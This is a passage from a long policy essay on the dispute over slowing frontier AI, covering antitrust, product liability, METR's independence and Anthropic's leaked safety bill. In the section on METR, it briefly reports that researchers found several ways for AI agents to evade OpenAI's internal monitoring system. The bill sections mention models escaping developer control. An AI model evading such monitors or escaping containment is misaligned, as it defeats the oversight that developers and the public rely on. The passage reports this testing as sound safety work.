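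The next day he told Bloomberg that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not ask for exemptions from antitrust law or liability in return. He felt that they were bargaining with the government, according to 凤凰网科技's summary. He also endorsed a post by Lina Khan, President Biden's Federal Trade Commission chair, which said that large AI companies must bear product liability for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology.

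Khan and Sacks make an unusual pair, since she was one of the technology industry's toughest opponents as FTC chair and he is an investor who wants less regulation. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, called Sacks "Elon Musk without the charm or the money" but agreed that liability is a key issue. He thinks the big technology companies have grown for 25 years by leaving other people to pay for the harm the companies cause.

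### Why one company may not slow down alone

Sacks advises companies to slow down voluntarily, which ignores a problem that economists usually explain with a payoff table. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If they move at the same speed, each earns 6 (in billions of dollars). If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 1. Racing also causes accidents that hurt the whole industry, costing each company 2 if one races and 4 if both do. Subtracting those losses gives the following profits.

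| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets −1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 8 instead of 6 if B slows down, and 2 instead of −1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 6 by slowing down. Even a company that wants to be careful will lose most of its business if it is the only one being careful.

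These numbers are invented, but people in the industry describe the same pressure. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement, quoted in Vanderpool (2026), about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that commercial competition could produce a race to the bottom on safety.

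Anthropic's behaviour since September partly supports Sacks. It has slowed down alone, by six weeks, in a race where Amodei says American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Its share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay, so investors did not obviously punish it, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. But Anthropic waits only 14 days before using a new model for research on the next one, while Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90. This is consistent with the table for a company willing to give up some of its lead but not all of it.

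The best argument for Sacks's position is that liability could change the payoffs in the table. Suppose a company that races expects to pay an extra *L* in damages to outsiders. Racing against a slow rival earns 8 − *L*, and racing against a fast one earns 2 − *L*. If *L* is more than 3, slowing down is better whatever the rival does, so nobody needs a waiver or a regulator. If *L* is between 2 and 3, each company wants to slow down only if the other does, so they need some way to check on each other, which embedded evaluators could provide. If *L* is less than 2, they race. Sacks's view therefore depends on how much a careless AI company should expect to pay in damages.

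### A safety agreement and a cartel can look the same

The table also shows why antitrust officials would be suspicious. Two companies that secretly fix prices face the same incentives, since each would gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. We therefore can't use the companies' profits to determine whether an agreement to slow down is a safety measure or a cartel. We have to look at its effects on everyone else, who would have fewer accidents but wait longer for better models.

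Companies could profit from a slowdown even if it made nobody safer. They would spend less on training, and customers who wanted a better model could not get one from a competitor. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", though they accept that safety talks could take place under a suitable structure. Their objection comes from the anti-monopoly side of politics, so suspicion of the exemption is not limited to people who want AI to move fast.

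A private agreement between today's leaders would, however, be a poor way to shut out startups, because Meta, Moonshot and every other developer that had not signed would be free to catch up while the leaders waited. Such a cartel lasts only if something keeps newcomers out. Amodei's November proposals could do that, because a legal limit on capability would bind anyone who reached the frontier and tend to preserve the existing order there. Sacks's charge is therefore stronger against an agreement combined with such a law than against an agreement alone.

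### What antitrust law already permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, almost automatically. For other agreements, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

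A company doesn't break antitrust law by deciding on its own to slow down, even if others do the same. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows everyone. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that such lobbying is legal even if its purpose is to hurt a competitor, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against trucks, the same rivalry that Stigler studied. Companies can usually work together on safety research and technical standards too, provided they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or release dates.

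An agreement among AI companies on how fast to improve their models is much riskier under antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge. Safety is not a general defence. A society of engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition was unsafe, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

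Sacks suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI "agree not to build" superintelligence, but the Sherman Act could prohibit such an agreement. He probably meant that each company should decide for itself, in which case the payoff table applies.

On 18 September, four paying users of AI products filed a proposed class action in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the four companies made subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow AI down. Stan reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that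 the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising an essay on the same day may not amount to one. But the lawsuit shows that the legal risk Amodei described is real. In June, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

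Amodei wrote that for antitrust reasons it would be "helpful for the U.S. government to mediate" the talks, or at least to enable them, as Erick Erickson quoted him in The Patriot Post. The presence of officials would not protect the participants from antitrust liability unless they followed a procedure that Congress had created. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape the Sherman Act merely because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

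The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Applying it to AI would be a stretch, but it shows that a waiver can be narrow and supervised. A waiver that covered only security threats and dangerous test results would give companies little chance to form a cartel. But Amodei's plan for limits on the rate of progress needs a waiver that covers the timing of new models, which would give them much more chance to do so.

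### What an approval regime would do

In August, before either pacing essay, Sacks called Amodei's ideas a "DMV for AI". The comparison is misleading about the cause of delays. Motor vehicle offices have queues because millions of people need a licence, but a rule for frontier companies might cover half a dozen developers. Delays would come from a shortage of qualified testers or from long tests.

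The power to block a model is a better reason to worry. Amodei wants testers to be able to stop both releases and internal training, and Anthropic's draft bill also contains blocking powers. Anyone with this power will face criticism if a model they approved causes a disaster, but much less if they delay a useful one, so they may be too cautious. They may also get used to the methods of the companies they see every day and distrust a newcomer with a different approach, even if nobody has bribed or lobbied them.

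Erickson argued that if approval depended on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not. For most startups the effect would be the opposite, since those below the threshold would not need approval. His argument does hold for a startup that wants to challenge Anthropic with its own frontier model. Sacks's objection on 30 November to the draft bill's 10²⁵ threshold was a separate argument, about which companies the law covers.

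The waiting period could slow development itself. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every six months, and a legal wait of 60 to 90 days stretches each cycle to eight or nine months. The company would then move 25% to 33% more slowly. If Chinese developers kept their pace, an American lead of six months would disappear in 18 to 24 months. This is the worst case, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited, and could use the new one for safety work. But the effect is far larger than a disclosure law would have, and Sacks's argument about China is serious here. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips at the same time, so his plan depends on export controls that the Trump administration has been loosening.

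Sacks's complaint that approval would displace liability has some precedent. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has specifically approved. A year later it let a patient sue over a drug's warning label, even though the agency had approved it. The rulings differed because Congress had written a clause preempting state law for devices but not for drugs. Whether AI approval would protect companies from lawsuits therefore depends on how Congress writes the statute.

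*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies", which directly answers Sacks. Amodei also says that companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which is a standard based on fault. Some product liability is strict, meaning that a manufacturer must pay even if it was careful, and this would cost Anthropic more than the standard Amodei describes.

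### How a product liability claim works

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. An injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, leading to losses a court can compensate. A defect can be a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design, or a missing warning. To decide whether a design was unsafe, many courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger.

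Courts have not fully resolved whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue design claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Anyone who wants liability to replace regulation has good reason to support a bill like this.

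Liability has two advantages over approval. A company usually knows more than an official about how to make its own model safer, and liability lets it choose the method. The cost also rises with the harm, so a startup whose product hurts nobody pays no damages. But lawsuits also have fixed costs. If defending a case costs $2 million, that is 4% of yearly revenue for a company with $50 million and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. Sacks's argument against audits therefore also applies to liability, which he prefers, though it applies less often and the burden can be heavy when it does.

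How well liability works depends a great deal on the kind of harm.

Suppose an AI health assistant tells a parent to give a child ten times the right dose of a medicine. The family can show that a simple check against a table of safe doses would have prevented the error, which helps prove a defective design. The conversation log and hospital records help prove causation. The losses, perhaps $2 million, are large for the family but small for the company. If the company expects many such claims, it will add the check. Sacks is right that this kind of danger, from a faulty consumer product, doesn't need a new approval agency.

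Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, costing the hospital $50 million. The hospital first has to find out which model the criminal used, which may be impossible if the model ran on a private server. The developer will then argue that the criminal caused the harm, that the hospital's security was poor, and that another model would have worked just as well. American courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product cases. If the hospital has a one in ten chance of winning, the developer expects to pay only $5 million, so it would not spend $20 million on a safeguard that would prevent the attack and save the hospital $50 million.

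**A catastrophe larger than the company.** A company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident with probability *p* would cause harm *H*, and the company has assets *A*, it expects to pay at most

*p* × min(*H*, *A*).

Suppose a company with $100 billion faces a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm, and could halve that chance by spending $2 billion a year. The spending would save society an expected $10 billion a year but would save the company only $500 million, so liability alone would not make it worthwhile for the company. For a developer with $20 million in assets, the same precaution would save $100,000 a year. When the possible harm is enormous, liability therefore gives small companies the least incentive to prevent it, which matters more as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

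Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still have money. When an AI system causes a modest accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. After a $10 million accident, that would mean about $90 million, which is too little to deter a company from risking trillions of dollars in harm. Congress could also require AI developers to carry insurance, as it does for nuclear plants. Insurers would then inspect the developers, and startups would have another fixed cost.

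Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the law needs both liability and regulation, because liability is vital but the incentives "do not line up". The arithmetic supports their view for catastrophes and, to a lesser extent, for cyberattacks, but it supports Sacks's view for ordinary products, which are what most startups sell. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will care mainly about those products.

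### Europe's liability rules

A new EU directive will soon test product liability for software. It treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects, so an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid service.

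The directive would help the family in the medicine example a great deal but do little for the hospital, because only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property or data that they use only for work. A patient injured by the attack might have a case. The directive sets no upper limit on damages, but a bankrupt developer could not pay them.

Constantin wrote that Europe had reached the same conclusion as Sacks about liability in February 2025. The European Commission decided that month to withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability. But the comparison leaves out the AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. The EU has chosen both liability and regulation, which is closer to Amodei's position.

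### Federal action without a new safety law

The American government has put pressure on AI developers without new legislation. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Other AI companies received demands too. The commission is using its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs models.

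The FTC's powers support Sacks's claim that existing law can constrain AI companies. The FTC can investigate before a victim sues, and it can compel a company to hand over records that a private plaintiff might never find. It is harder for the FTC to set general safety standards for frontier models, because it usually has to show that a particular practice deceived or unfairly injured consumers. An investigation under a broad old law can also be less predictable for a company than a specific new law.

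The White House used persuasion. On 14 September Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI in a series of posts, and he told Jensen Huang, in a phone call on stage at an event, that the push for a slowdown was political. But on 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei says the accord also supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

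Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is close to what Sacks had asked for two weeks earlier. No regulator can fine a company simply for ignoring the accord, though the FTC has long treated a broken public promise as a possible deception of consumers. Because the accord is voluntary, each company in the payoff table has the same incentive to cheat as before, unless the audits let the others see who is cheating.

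### Whether METR is independent

Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. Erickson quoted Sacks as telling the companies to stop pretending that METR is independent "when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

METR does have ties to Anthropic. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. Christiano was later one of the first trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, and left in 2024. Many of METR's staff and donors, and some of Anthropic's early investors, belong to the same fairly small community of people who worry about AI risk. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its largest known grant, about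 $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists organised by TED.

METR's work in October 2026 seems too critical to be a favour to Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and only slightly because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, partly because of examples left out of the public version.

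Two days later METR published a report about OpenAI. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety group, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since said it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

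These reports make it hard to argue that METR protects Anthropic from embarrassment. They don't fully answer Sacks, because an evaluator can be financially independent and still share its clients' assumptions. If METR's staff are inclined to see AI as dangerous, their criticism will usually support more safety work and evaluation, which Anthropic also wants governments to require. The best check is whether researchers with different views and the same access find the same gaps. OpenAI's decision to extend its monitoring suggests that at least one of the gaps was real.

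Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who its friends are. Under the September plan, Anthropic invites the evaluators and could presumably stop inviting them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. The November proposal partly addresses this objection, since licensed testers could block a model.

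Sacks accepts standards for transparency and audits, provided that the auditors have no cosy ties to any AI company. Applied strictly, this condition would exclude many people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned to at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A workable version might bar auditors from owning shares in AI companies and from moving straight into jobs there.

There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that dirty plants met the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a different system there in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements.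 Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less. A law could assign evaluators to AI companies in the same way and charge each company in proportion to its revenue. That would meet most of Sacks's objection to METR and reduce the fixed cost he fears for smaller developers. However, random assignment needs several competent evaluators, and few organisations can yet do METR's job.

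## Anthropic's leaked bill, attacked from both sides

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Sacks attacked it the next day as too broad. Safety advocates were angrier than he was, but they objected that the bill would do too little to stop dangerous models, and some accused Anthropic of putting its own business first.

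The draft bill is a better test of the charge of regulatory capture than Anthropic's speeches, because a bill has to specify who pays, who decides and which dangers it covers. Anthropic stood by the draft at first. Bot Mutiny reported that a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

### The draft and the FRONTIER Act

Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each covered developer and its frontier models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal court to block the model's release or use. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage,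 or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves | Licensed verifiers for "very large" developers; an outside auditor for "large" ones |
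| Who pays | The developer may, if the pay doesn't depend on the results | The developer may pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same figures, with a longer list of causes |
| How to halt a model | Commerce asks a federal court | Commerce issues an emergency order |
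| Later changes | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce writes both kinds of rules and can update them |
| State law | Overrides frontier safety laws and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides similar laws, without the ban on suspensions |

Some advocates complained that the draft's harm thresholds were too high, but the FRONTIER Act, the bill that critics preferred, uses the same ones. Its list of causes of harm is longer than the draft's and includes chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. But the harm must arise "from a single incident", according to the U.S. House text. A model that stole $10 million a thousand separate times would cause $10 billion in losses but arguably never meet the definition.

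The draft is also stronger than the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, praised its rules on company security and its provisions for models that escape containment or automate AI research.

### Evaluators who need customers

The draft would stop a developer from paying an evaluator more for a good result, but the evaluator would still want next year's contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price, since the draft sets no standard that evaluators must meet. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom factories chose and paid, show that this fear is realistic.

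The FRONTIER Act would deal with the problem by licensing verifiers, so that a lenient one would risk losing its whole business. To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining how it will test a developer's safety practices. Commerce must revoke the licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier shows that it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out.

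Fathom, a group that supports the bill, likes this mix of competition and accountability because verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. The policy newsletter Policy Gradients similarly argues for leaving the tests to specialists while Commerce sets the licensing criteria.

However, revocation works only if somebody discovers the bad approval, and with catastrophic risks that might not happen until the catastrophe. Licensing also lets an official decide who can sell evaluations. If Commerce licensed only two verifiers, they could charge a great deal. The bill limits the damage to startups by requiring licensed verifiers only for "very large" developers, whose revenue averages more than about $1.7 billion a year. Even a $5 million assessment would be at most 0.3% of such a company's annual revenue.

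The draft's weak standards fit poorly with Sacks's theory. Anthropic's draft would let almost anyone offer a cheap evaluation, whereas a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would favour expensive evaluations by a few approved firms.

The 72-hour deadline also has a gap. The 72 hours start when the evaluator completes the assessment, so an evaluator who found a serious danger in the first week of a three-month assessment might have no duty to report it until the end. A sensible evaluator would report it sooner, but one anxious to keep a client could wait.

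### Who can stop a model

The bills differ most sharply on emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The LessWrong forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the order could even cover a model the developer uses only internally.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge to halt a model. It would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", objected that it doesn't require the court to consider how the public would suffer if the model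 stayed available.

Calvin's objection is mostly right, since the court would already have found a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and could hardly ignore it. But the provisions Hashim describes would not require the judge to treat a risk to five million people as worse than a risk to 51.

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of causing harm *H* in the next two weeks, and blocking it for those weeks would cost the developer and its customers *B*. A court that weighed the two sides evenly would block the model if

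*p* × *H* > *B*.

If the developer earns $50 billion a year from the model, a two-week halt costs it about $1.9 billion in revenue, before counting any loss to customers. A developer that earns $50 million would lose about $1.9 million. With a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, *p* × *H* is $1 billion, so the court would block the small company's model but leave the large company's equally dangerous one on the market.

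This makes some sense, because halting a popular model would disrupt more people. But it would still give incumbents a considerable advantage, and it supports Sacks's charge better than the compute threshold he attacked. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the same problem. Its licensed verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a model with more users will usually have larger benefits. Its emergency orders, however, depend only on the risk, at least under the bill's definition of "imminent catastrophic risk".

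The requirement to go to court also helps small companies, because a Commerce Secretary who had to prove an imminent danger to a judge could not easily keep newcomers out the way the Civil Aeronautics Board did. This provision upset safety advocates most, but it also goes furthest towards meeting Sacks's objection to approval regimes.

### Which state laws would disappear

Anthropic's draft would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Hashim. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. Neither bill would affect state laws on child safety. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic's draft would also leave civil rights laws in place.

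The draft goes further in one respect, because it is written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law. Hashim cites critics including Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which the draft would displace.

Anthropic's condition for preemption is that the federal law be at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals, but it need not be as rigorous as the state laws it would replace. A bill that enacted only those proposals would meet the condition even if Illinois already had a stricter law.

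The loss of state law would matter less if federal rules could improve. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would then have to review them every year. Anthropic's draft has no such mechanism, so only Congress could strengthen it. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

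A fixed law helps small developers, who can read it once and know what it requires. It also leaves fewer decisions for lobbyists to influence later. But AI changes so quickly that a law nobody can update will probably protect the public poorly within a few years.

### What Anthropic would gain

The table lists the effects of the draft's main provisions. A "smaller rival" here means a company that the draft covers, since a startup it doesn't cover would have no duties under it.

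| Provision | Effect on a smaller rival | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Paid evaluations | A larger share of revenue | A small cost |
| 72-hour reports | Little, unless its model is dangerous | A real constraint, because its models are among the most capable |
| Security, containment and automated-research duties | A burden, especially if its security is weak | A real constraint, though it does some of this already |
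| Court approval for a halt | Protection from officials | The same protection, with far more revenue at stake |
| Weighing the harm of a halt | Some help | Much more help |
| Preemption of state frontier laws | Less duplicated work | Less duplicated work, and escape from stricter state rules |

Most of the burdens are modest, and they fall on Anthropic as well as its rivals. The most valuable provisions shield developers from government. Anthropic's total gain from a law, *G*, is roughly

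*G* = *R* + *S* − *C*,

where *R* is the extra revenue from weaker competition, *S* is what it saves by avoiding stricter rules, and *C* is its cost of complying. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking *R*, while the safety advocates' complaint is about *S*.

*R* is probably small, because a compliance bill of $5 million a year would rarely put a covered rival out of business. *S* could be much larger. If a law reduced the yearly chance of a two-week halt by one percentage point, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would save an expected $19 million, almost four times the assumed cost of compliance. These figures are only illustrations, but *S* would exceed *R* under most plausible assumptions.

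That makes the advocates' version of the charge more convincing than Sacks's. The draft would also be an odd way to hurt competitors, because OpenAI and Google would get the same protection from Commerce. It looks more like the weak regulation that most experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared.

Anthropic may have had a better reason for wanting judges involved. By June it was in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, The Next Web reported, and was preparing to go public. Hashim thought the draft was plainly written by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Mowshowitz wrote, less kindly, that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

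A company in that position could sincerely want strong safety rules and still fear giving a hostile administration the power to order a halt. Other developers should share that fear, since a later administration might have different enemies. Anthropic's draft gives developers the most protection by making Commerce win in court first, but Congress could guard against abuse without that requirement. For example, it could allow a halt of a few days and require a judge's approval to extend it.

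### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days. He wrote that policymakers had asked what the company's June framework might look like as a bill, and that some newer ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were not ready to become law. He accepted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down, and that the draft already preserved their common law on liability.

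The promised revision would please advocates but weaken the single national standard Sacks wants. If states could set their own standards for evaluators, a developer might again need several evaluations to satisfy every state.

Cimino was less willing to give way on blocking. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, as they do for urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. But he said the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He added that the bill would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. He took the figures for harm from California law but thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

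The workplace comparison partly works against him. The Labor Secretary must ask a court to act on an imminent danger, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the court can issue a temporary order, lasting up to five days, without first notifying the employer. In practice, this stops the danger before the two sides argue the case. Mowshowitz wants the same sequence for AI because some mistakes with a frontier model could never be undone. He says the government already acts this way informally, citing its treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that a formal power would be much better if companies could quickly challenge its use in court.

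He also thinks the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the developer. If so, a developer could leave Commerce with no case to take to a judge by choosing a lenient evaluator, who would find nothing to report.

### What Amodei said in December

Amodei gave a different account of the draft on 7 December, in the same long post that defended Anthropic's record on SB 1047 and SB 53. He said he had never read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that his team had gone beyond its task by turning a set of concepts into a complete document, and that the language on preemption was too broad.

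iFeng's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese report on the post and the reaction to it, gives more of his explanation. Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes but said the text was not even a first draft of a bill. He had not read it precisely because it was not a serious attempt to pass one. In a real campaign, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress. For SB 1047 he had personally written several possible structures for the bill and most of the letter that proposed amendments.

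His explanation is plausible, and it makes the draft weaker evidence of his own intentions. It excuses Anthropic less, because its staff presumably wrote what they thought the company wanted, and its spokesperson had told Politico in October that Congress should act on these policies. One might also have expected a company that says AI could be catastrophic to check a text on the subject before sending it to Congress.

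Amodei also said that Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He believed it had played a key part in passing the strongest state law, in Illinois, yet the draft would have overridden it. Someone suspicious of Anthropic could argue that it wanted strict state laws to trade for a gentler federal one. The simpler explanation is that its state and federal teams were working at cross purposes, which fits Amodei's admission that the preemption language went too far.

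His more interesting argument, in defence of the courts, was that a regulator with unlimited power to block models might be lenient in practice because it never has to justify its decisions to a judge, while one that must go to court often develops stricter standards. This could happen, since an agency that expects to argue about evidence has a reason to collect it. But a judge would see only the cases that Commerce chose to bring. If officials friendly to developers left a dangerous model alone, the draft's court process would never begin. Nor would other lawsuits be likely to help, since the Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Court review would therefore do very little about officials whom developers have captured, though it does protect developers from officials who are too harsh.

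### Why both sides can call it capture

iFeng reported that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, replied to Amodei's post by listing six steps to regulatory capture. In his list, chief executives draft laws to regulate themselves, they fund politicians, the politicians pass the laws, regulators receive broad discretion, the industry shapes how regulators use it, and consumers suffer. Massie thought AI had reached about the third step, the passage of the laws.

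The beginning of Massie's list describes Anthropic's conduct reasonably well, but the step about broad discretion does not fit the draft, which would give Commerce hardly any. That step fits the FRONTIER Act much better, because the Act's Commerce official would license the verifiers, write the requirements and raise the thresholds. The list therefore gives a reason to worry about the FRONTIER Act, which safety advocates prefer to the draft. They see the draft's lack of discretion as a favour to industry.

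Both criticisms can be true because they concern different features of a bill. Sacks objects to how many companies it covers, and would raise the threshold or drop the bill. Advocates object that it demands too little of those companies, which would let incumbents escape stricter rules. They would give officials more power and hold evaluators to higher standards. A bill that was both too broad and too weak would help incumbents in both ways.

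Evidence for one accusation therefore doesn't support the other. The cheap, self-certified evaluations that advocates condemn make the draft less likely to crush Anthropic's competitors. A strict licensing system would address the advocates' criticism, but it would make Sacks's accusation more credible if it applied to small companies.

A compromise on which companies to cover should be fairly easy. Sacks says some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, the ones that most worry safety advocates. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office also presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to spare smaller innovators from federal red tape.

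Emergency powers are harder to agree on, because advocates want officials to act before a court does, and Sacks distrusts officials who can hold up a model. A halt that expired after five days unless a judge extended it would give each side part of what it wants. Commerce could stop a dangerous model overnight, but an official who wanted to keep a newcomer out of the market would have to produce evidence within five days.

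## Financial interests on both sides

Sacks and the safety advocates agree that Anthropic's draft bill would serve Anthropic. But almost everyone in this dispute, including Sacks, has a financial interest in it. While he was czar, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, held stakes in hundreds of AI companies. In the 2026 elections, OpenAI's president helped pay for a campaign against strict AI rules, and Anthropic's staff helped pay for one in favour of them.

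An interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact. When someone makes a claim, the odds that it is true change as follows:

odds after = odds before × *P*(makes the claim | it is true) / *P*(makes the claim | it is false).

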